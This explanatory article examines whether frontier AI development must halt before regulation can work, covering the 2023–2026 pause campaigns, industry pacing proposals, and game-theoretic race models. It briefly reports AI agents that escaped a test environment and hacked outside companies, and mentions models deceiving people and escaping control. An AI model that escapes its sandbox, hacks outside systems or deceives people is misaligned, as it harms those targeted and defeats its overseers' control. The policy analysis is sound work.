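# Must frontier AI development stop before it can be regulated?

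## The AI race and the calls to stop it or slow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. A few American companies lead that work, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and each government backs its own country's companies. Since 2023 scientists and campaigners have asked the companies to stop or slow down, and in 2026 several of the companies' chief executives began to ask for something similar. These appeals have led to a dispute over whether governments can regulate the companies while they race or whether the race has to end first.

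### Who is racing, and for what

The leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also build large models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are among the best known Chinese labs.

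Estimates of how far Chinese companies trail American ones vary with the measure and with who is measuring. *China narrows the AI gap* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3% by October. Other estimates are in months, and test percentages can't be converted into them. Mozilla puts Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download) about four months behind the American frontier, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the lag could reach nine months, citing American export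 controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger rival's outputs. On either estimate in months, American developers would lose their lead if they paused for a year while Chinese developers kept up their present speed.

The main input to the race is compute, meaning the chips and running time that developers use to train, test and serve AI models. According to the Bloomberg analysts, American companies rely on plentiful but expensive Nvidia chips, while Chinese firms spend less and may give up some performance. Compute also matters to would-be regulators because it is easier to measure than intelligence. The organisers of the 2023 open letter, discussed below, suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough proxy for the resulting model's power.

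The companies compete mostly for customers and capital. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic has spoken of a total market of $30 trillion. The sums already at stake are large enough to make restraint expensive. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, a leaked Anthropic prospectus in late September laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The prospectus also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

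Governments compete for an advantage that is harder to put a price on. In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the official American view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The US also has a domestic stake in the race, since roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

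Race dynamics are the pressure each competitor feels to go faster because its rivals might. Even cautious companies can feel this pressure. Suppose two companies would both rather go slowly together than race together. Each may still reason that it will win the market by racing if the other slows down, and lose it by slowing down if the other races, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and journalists have applied the term to AI companies, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The usual solution is a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competitors alike. The worry about unilateral restraint, where one company or state slows down while its rivals remain free not to, is that it does not change the rivals' reasoning.

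### Why 2026 raised the stakes

For most of the history of AI, people did the research and computers ran the experiments. AI systems are now starting to do the research as well. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In September OpenAI said that it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern". Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous problems in mathematics.

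Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry, and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of it.

A company with a better model can now also use it to do better research, so a lead of a few months may grow instead of closing, and companies have more to lose by falling behind. The people who are supposed to check the models, inside the companies and in government, have less time between one model and the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature can easily spend four years on a single law. Amodei writes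 that AI took only that long to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

### Halting, pausing, pacing and regulating

Some apparent disagreements in this debate arise only because people use "stop", "pause" and "slow down" loosely, so the terms are worth distinguishing.

A halt means stopping the work that makes frontier models more capable, with no date set for resuming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that people might lose control of advanced AI, called for one in 2023. He thought a six-month break was far too short because learning to make such systems safe might take decades.

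A pause is a halt meant to be temporary, ending on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The six-month pause that Yudkowsky found too short is the standard example of one with a set end date. A pause with conditions can last much longer, and if nobody ever meets them, it is hard to tell from a permanent halt.

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping the work. Amodei's September proposal is an example, and he explicitly said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His aim is to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

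None of these is the same as regulation, though a law could impose any of them. Meaningful regulation means binding rules that can delay, change or block a frontier system. Disclosure duties fall short of that because a developer can carry on once it has published or reported what is required. Voluntary pledges are not binding. For example, OpenAI said in September that it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, which is a voluntary pledge because the policy is the company's own. A statute requiring the same reports would create a disclosure duty. It would be meaningful regulation if it also let a regulator hold back the company's next model until the company had dealt with the cause of an incident.

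The best-known pledge of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called the compact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But it is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a company could leave it without breaking any law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

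### The calls to stop or slow, 2023 to 2026

The first call to reach a wide public came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk. The signers also wanted more government regulation, independent audits before companies trained new systems, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

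No laboratory observed the pause. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. A year later, the Future of Life Institute itself noted that the companies had instead invested heavily in infrastructure to train even larger models. GPT-5 came out in 2025. Observers did, however, credit the letter with giving governments a new sense of urgency.

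Amodei has since given a different reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. Amodei compares this to trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection was only to the timing, and by Amodei's own account it no longer applies, because today's models offer plenty to study.

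In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, put that job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group campaigns for a pause under which powerful general AI systems could be trained only if their safety can be guaranteed. It also wants an international safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members protested at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels the same month, outside the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, and in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The governments at Bletchley Park signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophe. Meindertsma thought this was a small first step and asked for binding treaties.

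In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new, narrower statement, calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people in nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition was to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. It is therefore a conditional pause, and it would still allow work that does not lead to superintelligence, though one of the standard objections is that it is unclear exactly where that line falls. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, lists AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders among the signers. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one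 in the US Congress. No government has enacted such a ban.

By then the calls were also coming from inside the industry. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signers later rose to 1,386, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence.

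According to the letter, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and society may need the option to gain time. But each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

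Some signers added comments, which differ in emphasis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that no single actor is willing to stop. Sutskever thought pacing would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

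In September the chief executives joined the calls to slow down. Pachocki had written on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed on Saturday, September 12. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m., and Musk quoted it an hour later with the words "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

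Commentators questioned from the start how much this agreement meant. Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down immediately, without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were trying to write rules in their own favour. Karpf, whose politics are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the leading company. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart.

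The executives did not come to support a halt either. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The same essay proposed legislation to slow development down.

### The question in dispute

Nearly everyone quoted above, except Bessent and Sacks, wants frontier AI development to be slower or safer than competition alone would make it. They disagree about whether a halt or joint restraint must come before regulation. According to the precondition argument, it must, because race dynamics prevent meaningful regulation until then. Opponents argue that a halt is the hardest measure to achieve, and that governments can create binding rules while development continues.

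## The argument that development must stop before rules can work

The precondition argument has five premises:

1. Rules strict enough to matter slow down whoever obeys them.
2. In a race, whoever slows down loses ground and may never recover it.
3. Companies therefore resist such rules, and no government will impose them on its own companies alone.
4. AI capabilities advance faster than legislatures write laws.
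5. A halt removes the loss of ground, because nobody is moving, and holds the target still while legislators work.

The conclusion is that development must halt before rules can work. The campaigners and researchers who come closest to making this argument each rely on only some of its premises.

### How well the premises hold

Strict rules slow people down almost by definition, but it is an open question how large the delay is compared with the lead at stake. In November Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. If only American companies obeyed the rule, those two months would use up between a fifth and a half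 of a lead of four to nine months, which is a significant loss but one a company could survive. Other strict rules cause less delay. A government's power to block a model, for example, barely slows a company until the government uses it.

A developer that slows down loses ground only if others keep going, and whether they do may depend on what they expect their rivals to do. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes two countries racing to build superintelligence. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity.) Each country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it gets there first and at 60% if its rival does. If its rival is rushing, a country does better to rush too, because winning would mean a lower risk and a world more to its liking. But if the risk is only 10% when neither rushes, a country whose rival is holding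 back would raise the risk to 50% by rushing, and may well decide that winning isn't worth it.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice is to match the other. An article in TIME makes the related point that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. Carlsmith does not claim that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush whatever the other side does, and would not want a joint slowdown. But if the example is roughly right, Bessent's certainty that the Chinese won't pause could help bring about the race he describes.

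The premise about resistance fails to distinguish companies from states. A statute binds every company in a country, so no company falls behind its domestic rivals by obeying it. Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company. A chief executive who resisted every strict rule would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic does resist going first. It wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but on its own it has promised only 14, as an experiment. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for much the same reason, since states routinely solve coordination problems between private actors.

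The premise is much stronger between countries, because no such authority stands above the United States and China. On December 6 Amodei said the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

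Few people dispute that AI moves faster than legislation, but a law that leaves the details to an agency does not have to keep up with every model. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, a qualified agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially. Delay is also a concern in itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how events and changes in AI development could leave governments less able to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. That is a reason to act early, but it supports an early rule as much as an early halt.

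The last premise is the weakest as it stands. A halt keeps developers from losing ground only if every serious competitor also halts. Stopping large training runs also wouldn't stop AI capabilities from advancing, because researchers can go on finding better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems doing the research could speed it up. The argument therefore works only if the halt is joint, covers research as well as training, and is checked by inspectors.

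### Why a common limit might be enough

A company falls behind only if it moves more slowly than its competitors. If they all slow down equally, none falls behind, whether they stop or continue at half pace. So even if strict rules are costly, and companies and states resist them because slowing down means losing the race, this supports joint restraint but gives no reason for everyone to stop.

A separate argument for stopping is that even slow progress is too dangerous. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He likens Amodei's plan to pace the frontier to slowing to about 50 km/h, and responds, "You need to stop the car!" After reading that Anthropic would wait only 14 days before using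 a new model for research, Häggström revised the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of Claude separated us from the point of no return, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days.

The image is persuasive if driving slowly doesn't help the driver see. Amodei thinks it does help, because pacing is meant to give risk prevention time to keep up. If the fog lifts at a steady rate, a slower car covers less ground before the driver can see the edge. How fast safety research is lifting the fog is a factual question that can't be settled by the image. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

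The image also leaves out what is lost by standing still. Carlsmith estimates that loss for an idealised world in which everyone obeys. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as a pandemic or nuclear war. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is still worthwhile provided it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations are given. Carlsmith thinks delay would easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. That supports stopping the car for a while, but not until the fog has cleared completely.

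### What "precondition" can mean

The strictest version of the argument is that meaningful regulation is impossible until development stops. A single binding rule that held back a frontier system during the race would refute it. A weaker version is that such regulation is possible but unlikely. This is a forecast, and its supporters also have to show that a halt is more likely than regulation without one. The weakest version is that governments could regulate first but would get better results by halting development first.

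Even PauseAI does not hold the strict version. In its October proposal, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries, especially the United States, could and should pause right away. It also wanted a treaty, because it thought nobody would risk a competitive advantage for long unless others did the same. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI says more bluntly that it does not expect any single company or country to pause. PauseAI uses race dynamics to explain why anyone is unlikely to pause alone, whereas the precondition argument uses them to explain why rules have to wait for a pause.

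Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development, set out the clearest pause-first position on December 1, 2026. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China". In Lifland's view, the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland reasons that if safety takes many years, the American lead is far too short to provide them, so an international deal is probably necessary.

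Yet Lifland does not think domestic rules have to wait for a pause. In the same post, Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block models. Lifland sees the pause as a first step towards a deal with China, and so claims only that pausing first is the better order.

It is uncertain whether a pause would work as a signal. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that if rival states see American AI development as a severe enough threat, they may become more likely to take extreme preventive action. The United States could lower that risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Pausing development is at most one way to demonstrate this restraint in how a state uses AI. Rivals would have more reason to believe a pause because it requires a sacrifice, but China could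 treat it as a chance to catch up.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, gives a different reason for stopping first. Grace thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much. In Grace's view, badly designed rules would mostly cause unintended slowing, which is a minor harm by comparison, and the risk of never restarting is low. Legislators could therefore stop development first and correct the details later. This is a reason to stop first, but it does not show that legislators would be unable to write good rules before a stop.

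Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to take any chance to delay or avoid it. That duty would apply even if excellent regulation were possible tomorrow and even if every rival kept going, so this is not a version of the argument that development must stop before rules can work.

Some proposals would set the rules before any pause. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would agree on the rule first and development would pause once AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable. A commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The worry is fair, and how serious it is depends on whether the institutes could recognise the danger in time.

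### A halt is itself a rule

The main logical objection to the precondition argument is that a binding halt is regulation. Someone has to define the forbidden work, pass the prohibition, look for violations and punish them. PauseAI's proposed pause, for example, is a licensing system with very strict terms. An international agency would approve large training runs and the deployment of models. The system would also include numerical thresholds, such as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, and inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

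The argument's premises apply even more strongly to a halt. If strict rules slow down whoever obeys them, and slowing down loses ground, then a halt loses the most ground, and companies and governments should resist it most. Suppose that a legislature passes a rule only when the political will behind it exceeds the resistance, and that resistance grows with strictness. Then enough political will for a halt is also enough for any weaker rule, so race dynamics cannot block strict rules and still allow a binding halt.

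A voluntary halt avoids the contradiction, since nobody has to enact it. But competitors who would lose ground by slowing down have the same reason to refuse a voluntary halt, or to abandon one they have joined. Campaigners also cannot assume that a modest, temporary pause will lead to a global one. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues, in the discussion below the essay, that calling a pause a stop-gap does not show this, and that one still has to ask whether the stop-gap is worse than nothing if no global pause follows.

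The objection refutes the claim that regulation is impossible without a halt. It also seriously weakens the claim that regulation is unlikely without one, because a halt then looks even less likely than regulation. It does not refute the view that halting first is better, since someone can hold that view and still accept that governments can pass strict rules now.

### Can a halt meet less resistance than other strict rules?

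To defend the argument, its supporters have to show that a halt is easier to obtain than its strictness suggests. They have three main replies, but some show only that a halt would be easier to enforce once it existed, which would not help if nobody could enact it.

One reply is that a halt is simpler to write and check. A regulator who approves models one by one has to judge whether each is safe, and the science for doing so is immature. Lifland thinks that contested judgement calls are unavoidable at present. A regulator enforcing a halt only has to find out whether forbidden work is going on. Carlsmith calls simply halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting", and argues that green-lighting is especially hard between rival states. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to see the developer's most valuable algorithms.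 If some of the body's staff came from China or secretly worked for China, the United States would assume that the algorithms had leaked. Enforcing a pure halt would not require developers to disclose their algorithms.

The simplicity of a halt is a real advantage, but mostly in enforcement. It might help slow legislatures draft a law sooner, but it does not compensate a company or a country for lost ground. Limits short of a halt can share this advantage, since a cap on the compute in a training run requires the same measurements whether it is set at today's frontier or somewhat above it. A halt also becomes less simple if it exempts safety research and harmless applications. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could verify restrictions on algorithms for decades, though a large coalition that controlled compute might be reasonably confident of compliance for at least a few years.

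Another reply is that a halt treats all rivals alike. A safety standard may favour the company that helped to write it, which is what Sacks suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting. Under a complete halt, no company could complain that a competitor got a licence, because nobody would get one. This could make a halt easier to enact, and on that point it is the better reply. But a halt would affect companies differently because it would fix them in their present order, which might suit the leader and would annoy the others. Even the leader might refuse if it expected its lead to grow. Carlsmith adds that a halt could in principle freeze everyone in place, but that in practice democratic countries might lose some or all of their lead through restraint. Other common rules, including a speed limit, can also treat competitors alike.

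The last reply is that a crisis may create the political will for a halt. Carlsmith thinks people judge the prospects of restraint too much by today's politics. He borrows from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares the example of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million personnel and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. A disaster caused by AI could make a halt easier to enact. It might also make states more willing to accept inspectors, at least while they were frightened. But the same disaster would make other strict rules easier to enact, so the possibility of one is not evidence that a halt has to come first.

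A narrower version of the argument is stronger. After a disaster, legislators may have only a few weeks to act before attention fades, and a prohibition might be the only strict measure they could draft in time. A halt would then come before other rules. But if officials had already drafted a licensing law, or agreed on a treaty with a trigger, they could use that instead.

### Three hard cases

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2026 against companies stopping alone, an idea he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". His definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), covers companies, their employees and whole countries, whether or not they expect others to keep racing. Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better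 Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If both fail, he wants careful companies to be in front so that they can use their lead to work on safety. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, finds this reasoning too convenient. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he points out that it has the same structure as the openly nationalist case for racing, which any competitor can make: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we must get there first.

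The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a milder version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that fits everyone. The objection that a halt is a rule does not apply to this conditional pause, because no legislature has to act. But the pause isn't meaningful regulation either, since the company can change its mind. It also does not remove the loss of ground unless others join, so it is not the halt that the precondition argument requires.

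A halt in one country is both a common rule for the companies there and unilateral restraint toward other countries. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Aaron Scher argues that a halt has to be global because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. A national halt could still be useful as Lifland's opening move, especially if the United States and China are in something like a stag hunt. But achieving one would weaken the precondition argument. If Congress halted American development while China continued, it would show that a government can impose the strictest possible rule on its own companies during a race.

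Finally, a law might contain no ban but require developers to prove that a model is safe before training it. If no developer can, this approval rule is in effect a conditional pause. PauseAI's proposal has this form, and it would permanently rule out training above its thresholds if nobody could ever guarantee safety. Carlsmith is wary of indefinite halts, but his preferred domestic rule is fairly close to this. Companies would have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and it would be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that they met clear standards. If no company could yet meet those standards, development would stop on the day the law took effect.

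## Models of how competition reduces safety effort

The precondition argument depends on the claim that race dynamics make companies move faster and take less care than they would if they could decide together. Since 2013, philosophers, economists and political scientists have modelled this claim mathematically. Their models help show what must be true for competition to reduce safety effort, meaning the staff, computing power and time a developer devotes to making its AI models safe and showing that they are. One of them also quantifies how much difference a common rule could make.

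### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 10%, so each can expect 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 45. If one company cuts its safety effort while its rival stays careful, it has an 80% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster rises to 30%. If both cut, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk of disaster is 50%.

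| | B stays careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays careful** | A 45, B 45 | A 14, B 56 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 56, B 14 | A 25, B 25 |

If B does not cut safety effort, A gets 56 by cutting and 45 by not cutting. If B cuts, A gets 25 by cutting and 14 by not cutting. So whatever B does, A does better by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and get 25, although each would have got 45 if neither had cut. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries in the same situation.

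The numbers in the table are illustrative, and a modest change to them removes the dilemma. If one company cutting its safety effort raised the risk to 45% instead of 30%, that company could expect 44 from cutting against a careful rival, slightly less than the 45 it gets by staying careful. It would still cut if its rival did, so the game is then Carlsmith's stag hunt.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds the same shift in a model of two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If the catastrophe would be mild, both states race. If it would be worse, each wants to pause provided the other does, and if it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader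 pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the model doesn't favour a pause by itself, because the result depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the founding model of an AI race, which later work has mostly extended or corrected. In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability that the AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work as intended, there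 is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

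The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning is worth *se*. Against this, the team adds a risk of ε to its own AI, which matters only if it would have won anyway, and with *n* teams that happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

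*s* = μ / (*en*),

and the probability of disaster is one minus that. If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The formula shows why more teams make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals would win only one time in five, so it seldom bears the risk it adds to its own AI, yet a small edge in speed is worth as much to it as it would be with fewer rivals. Enmity has a more direct effect, because a team that hates to lose will accept more risk to avoid losing.

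Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
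| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information raises the risk in every row of the table, a result the paper calls surprising. Teams that know their own capability can compensate for weakness by taking risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if teams are fairly friendly and skill matters little. More teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five.

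The information in the model is about who is ahead, whereas a disclosure law might require companies to publish the results of safety tests, so the finding is not an argument against such laws. In practice, though, rivals would learn something about both safety and who is ahead from a detailed account of what an AI system can do.

### Luck, market size and waiting for others

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. If two states are equally capable but one drops all its precautions while the other drops none, the reckless state wins 73% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 99.8% of the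 time at 6. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because cutting safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

Luck also changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities leads states that are far apart to compete less, but it leads states that are close to cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their worked example. Below that, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By the time it learned otherwise, in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

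Whether AI companies should know how advanced their rivals are depends on how much luck affects progress in AI research. Nobody has measured this, and it may be changing. If AI systems take over research and make progress more predictable, luck will matter less and decisiveness will rise.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Each state then cares less about its own precautions, because they protect it from only part of the danger. If enmity is total and both systems matter equally, states that know nothing about capabilities choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's system were dangerous. This version seems closer to competition between AI companies, since a model from the company in third place could also escape control.

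*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models safety as a budget choice instead of an abstract level. Companies divide scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, more of them go into speed. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

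Wioletta Dziuda argues in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company that stays out of the AI race would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why executives can sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it. The premise that companies resist strict rules may not hold when the rules cover the whole industry. According to Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, companies may welcome such rules because common constraints relieve them of the pressure to cut safety.

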